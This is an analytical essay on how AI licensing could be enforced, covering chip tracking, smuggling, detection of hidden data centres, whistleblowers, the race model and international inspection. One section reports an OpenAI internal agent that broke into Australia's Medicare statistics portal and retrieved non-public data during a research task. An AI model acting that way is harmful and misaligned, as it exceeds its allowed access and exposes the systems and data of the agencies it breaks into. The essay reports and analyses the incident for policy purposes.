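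Nvidia has started some tracking of its own. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for Commerce Department audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia can demand this because almost every large AI developer wants its chips, which is the advantage Hibbard saw in concentrated manufacturing.

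### What smugglers can already move

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and reports that some chips reached China through Southeast Asia.

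One criminal case gives an idea of the quantities. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of which they had only tried to send. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If a hidden project got them all and ran each at 10^15 operations per second, it would reach California's threshold in

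10^26 ÷ (5,300 × 10^15) ≈ 1.9 × 10^7 seconds, or about seven months.

Chips run slower in practice than their rated speed, so a year and a half is more likely. Even so, a single smuggling ring dealt in enough hardware to matter to a licensing agency. Investigators caught this ring, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

### Electricity and buildings

The largest projects need far more than 5,300 chips. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 58 days at full speed to perform that many, and several months in practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of such a cluster at about 130 megawatts, so analysts could look for it in electricity grid records. A project might generate its own power instead, but it would need as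 much as the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes other ways to find hidden projects. Infrared satellite images can show the heat a site gives off. Data centres also need many specialised parts besides AI chips, so suppliers' records may reveal a customer who has no declared site. Inspectors can compare the plans of a known data centre with the finished building to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. A site under water, or one with very careful security, could still escape detection.

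Most of these clues fade with time. The work a chip does per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continued for five years, the same computing would take

130 ÷ 1.6^5 ≈ 12 megawatts.

There were already around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at an earlier count. A hidden project of that size would look like any of them from the road, so an agency would have to find out what each one was doing. Better training methods would shrink the project further.

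### Informers and whistleblowers

Hibbard also relied on informants to expose hidden projects. He wrote that it is hard to build AI "without a lot of people knowing something about it", and that members of any outlaw community take bribes, fall out and turn each other in. The police would have to cultivate these informants. He wanted an aggressive public movement partly to keep the police from being corrupt or lazy.

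Eugen Leitl, a participant in an earlier mailing-list debate, had made a more intrusive proposal. He wanted to slow AI down until people could copy human minds into computers. In Leitl (2002), *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, he suggested that the authorities track hardware purchases, published research and competent AI researchers. He admitted that these measures guaranteed nothing, but thought anyone who expected a loner to succeed without leaving traces was "wildly optimistic".

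Numbers support the general idea. Suppose each person who understands a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it that year is

0.99^200 ≈ 13% with 200 people, and 0.99^20 ≈ 82% with 20.

Informers are therefore good protection only against large projects. The Manhattan Project, though, employed well over 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers, mainly because managers told most workers nothing about its purpose. A few of those who did know informed the Soviet Union. Electricians and security guards at a data centre could also be unaware of what is trained there. The number of people who know may also fall, because AI systems now do part of the research that once needed large teams.

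The law has begun to help employees of known companies report dangers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers, large and small, from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. The act protects only employees whose job includes addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a programmer who discovers a problem by chance may have to rely on more general laws. In Europe, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

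These rules protect honest people from losing their jobs. Somebody in an illegal project has more to fear from prosecution than from losing a job, and would need immunity and perhaps money to come forward. American securities law offers a model, under which the government pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in a large case. A case against an illegal AI project may not produce a fine to share, so Congress would have to fund the rewards. The rewards would probably still be the cheapest tool in Hibbard's plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that human sources such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews could be ready for this work in less than a year, which is less time than it would take to redesign a chip.

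### Unreported work inside a known company

None of these methods would have helped with a case that embarrassed the Australian government in 2026. Everybody knew where OpenAI was and what it did. On 19 June one of its internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released in November:

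| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency that runs Medicare notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
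| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected.

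Unlike a secret project, which hides its existence, a licensed company can keep quiet about a single system or event even while inspectors are on site. In this case, OpenAI may not have been hiding anything for the first 54 days. It found the breach in a review of billions of past runs, so its staff had probably not noticed it before then. Chip certificates would not have helped, since a company like OpenAI would have had them.

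An agency would have to rely on records and deadlines. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) recommends that a well-funded project keep a "flight recorder", a log of everything that goes into the AI, on storage that nobody can overwrite. Embedded inspectors could search such a log without waiting for the company's review.

Reporting deadlines would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but they need careful wording. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, counted from when the developer discovers the incident. The Medicare breach might not have counted, because the act's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The Australian agency also took a day and a half to open the email, so a reporting rule needs somebody on duty to read the reports.

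### Slowing down the wrong projects

The most common objection on the mailing lists was that inspection would burden the projects that obey the law and leave the others free to win. Hibbard replied on 26 May 2003 that an unlicensed project would also be burdened, because it would have to conceal its computers, staff and network use, while large companies and government agencies would put their resources into the legal effort. He cited an American defence budget of $0.4 trillion and worldwide information technology spending of $3 trillion, and said he could easily imagine a federal project for safe AI with a budget on that scale.

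The evidence since then mostly supports him about the disadvantages of hiding. A smuggler pays extra for chips, can't call the manufacturer when they break and has to spread them over several sites, which slows training. But the burden of obeying the law depends on how the agency behaves. If it takes two months to decide on each training run, a legal project with a hundred times the smuggler's computing power will hardly suffer. If a dispute over one reward model stops work for two years, the legal project may lose its lead.

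Another objection was that a hidden project might use AI to destroy the world first, for example with "grey goo", microscopic machines that copy themselves out of control. Hibbard admitted this was possible but said nanotechnology or engineered germs might do the same without AI. He thought regulation would add little to that danger, whereas leaving AI unregulated would almost certainly produce unsafe machines.

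That is the right comparison, though his figures were guesses. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 60% without regulation. With regulation, there is a 30% chance of one from a licensed or hidden project that would have existed anyway, and the law adds 10 percentage points by slowing the careful projects and letting a hidden one overtake them. The total is 40%, so the law is still worth having. It would do more harm than good only if the slowdown added more than 30 points. Someone who thinks inspection rarely finds faults should expect a smaller benefit, and will be less willing to accept any slowdown.

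### When there are only days to act

All this assumes that an agency has time. Informers, satellites and courts are all too late if a hard takeoff has started, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* a hard takeoff takes only "days or hours". News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to get from an OpenAI server to the prime minister's office, and police who hear of a secret laboratory need time to get a warrant.

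Hibbard expected years or decades instead. In 2005 he added that a machine would have to learn about the world through long contact with people, which would be "time consuming and hard to conceal". That argument looks weaker now, because a language model learns a lot from text that a project can download and use in secret.

Tools that work before the takeoff do not have this problem. A chip without a certificate stops at the start of a large run, whatever the run would have produced. Yudkowsky's own fears partly support this approach. On 10 May 2003, he agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers are the most dangerous, but for a different reason. He feared that people who do not understand intelligence might use "truly insane amounts of computing power" to produce it by brute force, without knowing how to make it friendly. A limit on unlicensed clusters would keep the largest machines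 away from these people. It would not stop a takeoff inside a licensed project, or one that needed only a small computer.

### Why license what nobody can ban

Hibbard's objection that a ban would be "technically impossible" to enforce also applies to his own licensing law, because the police would have to find the same hidden laboratories to enforce either one.

Yudkowsky had made the argument against a ban in more detail two years earlier. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* predicts that computing power would keep growing under a ban, bringing AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". A ban would also take research out of public view and hand the lead to people less likely to care about safety. The objection about computing power applies just as much to Hibbard's licence, but the objection about secrecy and safety applies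 less, because careful developers could go on working in the open.

That difference can be large. Suppose the police find 80% of illegal projects before they do any harm. If a ban drives ten groups underground, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

If eight of the ten accept licences and only two hide, the chance that at least one escapes the police is 1 − 0.8^2 = 36%. The same police therefore have an easier job under a licensing law, provided most developers prefer inspection to hiding.

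But a ban also has advantages. If all large AI clusters are illegal, inspectors who find one don't have to determine what it is for. Under licensing, a hidden project can buy chips from the same dealers as legal companies, hire people they have trained and read the papers they publish. Legal research also keeps reducing the computing power that a hidden project needs. Yudkowsky accounted for this in his 2023 call for a moratorium, which asked governments to track every GPU sold and to set a ceiling on training runs that would come down as methods improved. Twenty years after their argument, he wanted hardware controls much like those Hibbard had proposed, but to enforce a ban.

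Hibbard's main answer was that legal projects would win. In his 2005 essay he wanted public money to help them "out-compete any outlaw efforts", and a simple calculation shows how much time this might buy. Suppose licensed projects have 100 times the computing power of the best hidden one, and the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. The hidden project reaches the same ability after

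log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

If the requirement falls tenfold a year, it needs only two years. Any delay that the agency causes comes out of that lead.

Hibbard's plan works only if the winners use their lead to stop everyone behind them, because hidden projects will otherwise still finish. He expected safe superintelligent machines to do this by taking over enforcement from governments. His case against a ban therefore depends on the quality of the first licensed superintelligence. Officials would have to trust it with the power to search for and shut down every rival, based on an inspection that cannot yet reliably find a hidden goal. If they waited for better inspections, the police would have to keep looking for projects that become smaller and cheaper every year.

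## Dealing with countries that do not take part

A foreign laboratory may not have to hide its work, because its government may have no licensing law or may want the AI system for itself. One of the objections Hibbard answered on 26 May 2003 was that some countries might leave AI unregulated even if most regulated it. Those countries could then take the lead while the others waited for inspections.

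Hibbard called countries that do not take part "a disturbing problem". He hoped the problem would shrink with time, because non-democracies were "gradually disappearing" and democracies were learning to work together. He also thought that democracies, being richer, might build a safe superintelligence before anyone else could build an unsafe one. He later wanted public research money to help the regulated projects stay ahead.

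Hibbard proposed treaties like those that control certain weapons. They would forbid military use of learning machines faster than a threshold N and set up international bodies like the IAEA to coordinate regulation and inspection. In 2005 he wanted treaties to spread the benefits of intelligent machines as well as the rules for them, which would give other countries a reason to sign.

### How the forecasts turned out

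Democracy has not spread as Hibbard expected. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, found that more countries declined than improved in every year from 2006 to 2024. The gap in wealth has also narrowed. At market exchange rates, the American economy was about seven times the size of China's in 2003 and about one and a half times in 2024.

The prediction that democracies would lead in AI was right. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on a common scale on 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, came first with 368 points. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. But private companies paid for most of the American lead. The US government spends a few billion dollars a year on AI research, while the largest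 technology companies each spend tens of billions or more on data centres.

International cooperation on AI has not divided democracies from other states. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

Nobody has concluded a treaty like Hibbard's, and his wording would no longer work because a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre chip reaches his threshold, N. The treaty would therefore forbid an army to run learning software on even one such chip. Military use would also be hard to define, since a program that plans a supermarket's deliveries can plan deliveries of ammunition.

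The objection about countries that do not take part has become more specific. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and hardware, and so would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in the institute's journal that China intends to cheat on any agreement, knowing that the rule of law would make Americans comply. R Street's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* predicts that no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries try to advance.

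These are good reasons not to sign an agreement that relies on trust, but weaker reasons to reject one that lets each side check the other. A country in the lead also has a reason to want a rule that slows everybody equally, because it would preserve that lead. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call arms control the exception when nations compete over weapons, but note that some successful cases had no binding treaty and a few had no formal agreement at all.

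### Paying for safe AI or policing the world

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, concluded that the United States should fund safe AI instead of regulating AI heavily. He expected any global agreement to fail, as nuclear disarmament had. Iran and North Korea would not give up their nuclear programmes, and he thought AI would be much harder to verify. There are few ways to build a nuclear bomb and all of them need large plants, but there may be many routes to advanced AI, and "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage". He argued that if only law-abiding countries held back, the worst governments would gain the most.

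McGinnis also thought officials didn't know enough to write clear requirements for a safe AI project. They couldn't offer a prize either, because nobody could define what would win it. He proposed research grants like those for medicine. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that would advance AI and include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. Safe AI with a head start could then help people guard against other kinds.

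Grants suit this kind of ignorance better than licences do. A grant panel can back ten ideas and accept that eight will fail, but an agency that licenses ten dangerous machines needs to be right about all of them. However, grants don't restrain a company that prefers to use its own money and methods. Hibbard wanted both grants and licences, and a government can fund safety research while it inspects everyone else. The most advanced work can also no longer be done in a garage, because it needs computing clusters that draw as much power as a town. Garage work may become possible again for older abilities as the cost of reproducing them falls.

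In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) called for international agencies that could inspect laboratories, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He admitted that this might sound as unrealistic as a ban, but he saw no other choice because the rules would have to be worldwide and in place before the first disaster.

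Hughes's history of arms control shows how hard it would be to get countries to accept inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing. Governments discussed adding inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies and its own biodefence research. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear sites either. A treaty can therefore fail because a dictatorship cheats or because a democracy refuses inspections, and AI companies also have many secrets to protect.

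Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI and wanted to spread surveillance through the world's computer networks, building on the groups that watch for computer viruses. He was wrong about training the largest models, which happens in enormous data centers. His point holds better for a finished model, because anyone with a copy can run it on ordinary rented machines.

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed with McGinnis that limits in one country might encourage others to go faster, and that a single country outside an agreement could cause a catastrophe. They cited the economist James Miller's warning that a country about to lose the race might start a nuclear war to stop the winner. They also cited Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who thought governments might act only after a shock like the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, when there might be too little time left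 to negotiate. Negotiators took about three years to write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force two years later.

Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation, because they thought an arms race was among the worst possible outcomes and because many technologies already have international rules. They did not claim to know which approach would work best.

### A model of the race

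*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why a race is dangerous. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

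A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team already had one chance in *n* of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

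*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, which gives *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If the answer is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any abilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
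|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and merging projects, which fits Hibbard's idea of one large government project. The danger also falls as *μ* rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's progress. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, so an inspectorate that published every country's progress could do harm.

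The model does not include licences, but they are easy to add. In this example, two teams know each other's abilities, *e* is 1 and the leader's ability is 1.6. Without a rule, the leader's safety equals its lead, because if it took more precautions, the follower could profitably overtake it. The example then adds a law that requires a safety level of at least 0.9. The table gives the approximate chance of disaster.

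| | Follower's ability is 1.0 | Follower's ability is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40% | 90% |
| The rule binds only the leader | 70% | 20% |
| The rule binds both | 0% | 0% |

When the rule binds only the leader, its score drops to 0.7 and the follower wins in both columns. The distant follower has to abandon most of its precautions to score above 0.7, which makes the disaster more likely, while the close follower can beat the leader with its safety just under 0.8, which makes the disaster much less likely than in a desperate race between equals. When the rule binds both, the distant follower can score at most 0.1 and the close one at most 0.6. The leader can beat either with full or almost full precautions, so the danger nearly disappears.

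The objection is therefore right that a one-sided rule can give a rival the lead, though this does not always increase the risk of an accident. That is little comfort to the leader's government, which, with *e* at 1, considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A shared rule is far better for the leader. The follower gains from it only if it would rather its rival succeed than everyone fail. A treaty that shares the benefits, as Hibbard wanted, would lower *e* and give the follower that preference.

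The model leaves a lot out. In it, abilities never change, there is only one winner, and teams cannot spy on each other or copy each other's work. Copying makes a large difference to how far a delay sets a team back.

### What a review costs

Raschka measured closed models' lead by counting back from the day each major downloadable model's weights came out to the first day a public closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and by 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days.

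Other measures give a larger lead. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they did not release, so none of these figures measures the gap between the best unreleased models.

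Suppose the leading country reviews each new generation for 60 or 90 days, the range in Amodei's plan, and the follower has no reviews. Suppose also that both countries take the same time to develop a generation, the leader starts 93 days ahead, and its developers make no progress during a review. A minus sign in the table means the follower is ahead.

| Reviews so far | Independent follower, 60 days each | Independent follower, 90 days each | Follower that copies, either length |
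|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 1 | 33 | 3 | 93 |
| 2 | −27 | −87 | 93 |
| 3 | −87 | −177 | 93 |

A leader can go through one review and stay ahead of a follower that develops its own models, but it would lose its lead at the second. A follower that only copies has to wait for each release, so a review delays both sides equally, provided the leader keeps the model from customers during the review. Amodei's wait applies to using a model to build the next one, so if the leader sold the model in the meantime, a foreign laboratory could use it for research while the leader could not.

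People disagree about which column describes China. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026), a commentary in Chinese, recalls that Chinese companies released little of note for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Many people took this as proof that the Chinese models depended on copying. The commentary treats Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared on 24 October and ranked fourth in the world on one index, as a counterexample. Moonshot AI also says that the gains in the previous version came from its own design work.

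The release is good evidence that Chinese developers can advance without easy copying, though it does not show how much copying helped them earlier. If half of a follower's progress comes from copying, each 60-day review shortens the leader's lead by about 30 days, and the lead is gone after three reviews. An agency could make the lead last longer by inspecting a model during training, which would leave less to check at the end.

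### What nuclear inspectors count

A review abroad would avoid the problem of a one-sided delay, but somebody would have to check that it happened. The IAEA can check on foreign governments largely because it counts physical material. A country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples and put seals and cameras on the stores. For each plant they calculate

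material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 100 and ends with 519, 1 kilogram is missing. Inspectors ask whether measurement errors could explain the difference. They also compare it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

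Inspectors can't weigh a reward system or detect it by its radiation, as they can with plutonium. They can notice when plutonium is missing from a store, but a developer can copy a reward model and leave the original in place. There is also no equivalent of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb. Changing one number that sets how much honesty counts can alter what a machine learns without making any file larger. To judge whether a reward system is dangerous, inspectors have to understand what it encourages, and even then the trained machine may have learned something else.

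The IAEA also has weaknesses that an AI inspectorate would share. Until 1991 its inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, partly on the same site. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but this did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. The treaty also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from the full inspections that other members accept. These five include the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would have to begin with.

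### What inspectors can check without seeing the design

Inspectors can count chips, and a cap on chips limits the size of the training runs a country can do. A single H100 would need about 3,170 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a country with fewer than 3,170 chips of that speed cannot do a training run of that size within a year, whatever software it uses. NIPP calls it a "category error" to apply "count-and-cap" verification to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapon. This is a fair objection to counting models, and it also points to a real drawback of capping chips, which would limit the number available to hospitals and businesses.

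Researchers have looked for methods that limit training without restricting other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. Using several independent methods would make cheating harder, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test some of the equipment.

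The difficulty is partly political. Openness could calm a rival's fears, but it can also expose a country's weaknesses (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2022). Some of the facts that inspectors might check reveal much more than others.

| Fact | How inspectors could check it | What they would learn about the design |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Visits, seals, supplier records and timed signals | Almost nothing |
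| Whether chips form one large cluster | Examining cables and measuring traffic between chips | Very little |
| Size of a training run | Power records, chip logs and repeating parts of the run | Little, if a sealed computer does the repeating |
| Whether the reward changed during training | Comparing digital fingerprints and repeating parts of the run | Little, for the same reason |
| What the reward encourages | Testing the graders and reward models | A great deal, unless a sealed computer reports only the result |

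Inspectors can therefore confirm that a country used the reward system it registered without learning what is in it. Judging whether the system is good is much harder, but nuclear disarmament offers a possible method. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a red or green light, without revealing how the weapon was made. A sealed computer could similarly run a foreign reward system on thousands of pairs of answers and report only how often the system scored the honest answer higher.

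Such a test would miss any fault its designers had not thought of, and a government that knew the questions could prepare for them. Both sides would also have to trust the computer. The survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy mentions a more ambitious version, in which intelligent machines inspect everything but are allowed to report only violations, though someone would first have to inspect those machines.

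Governments would also need to agree on what AI systems should be rewarded for. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values", which few democracies would accept as a reward. Hibbard's proposal to reward human happiness sounds less divisive, but each government would want its own experts to label which faces are happy. States could more easily agree on a short list of things that no reward should encourage, such as an AI deceiving inspectors or copying itself without permission. Until tests of rewards improve, a treaty would do better to limit chips and training runs and leave most inspection of rewards to national agencies.

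### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked for the missing tools in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatures. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Employees of Google and Meta also signed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

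The letter warns that progress may speed up sharply once AI automates AI research, and that society may need to "buy time". It accepts the competition objection, saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates the letter, because the signatories asked for the ability to slow down and did not say when anyone should use it.

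Their request has some support outside the companies. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also calls for faster work on verification, so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements.

The US government's main steps since the letter have been either domestic, such as the deadline for hiring outside auditors, or aimed against China, such as the bill on tracking exported chips. The bill's location checks are also among the tools an international agreement would need.
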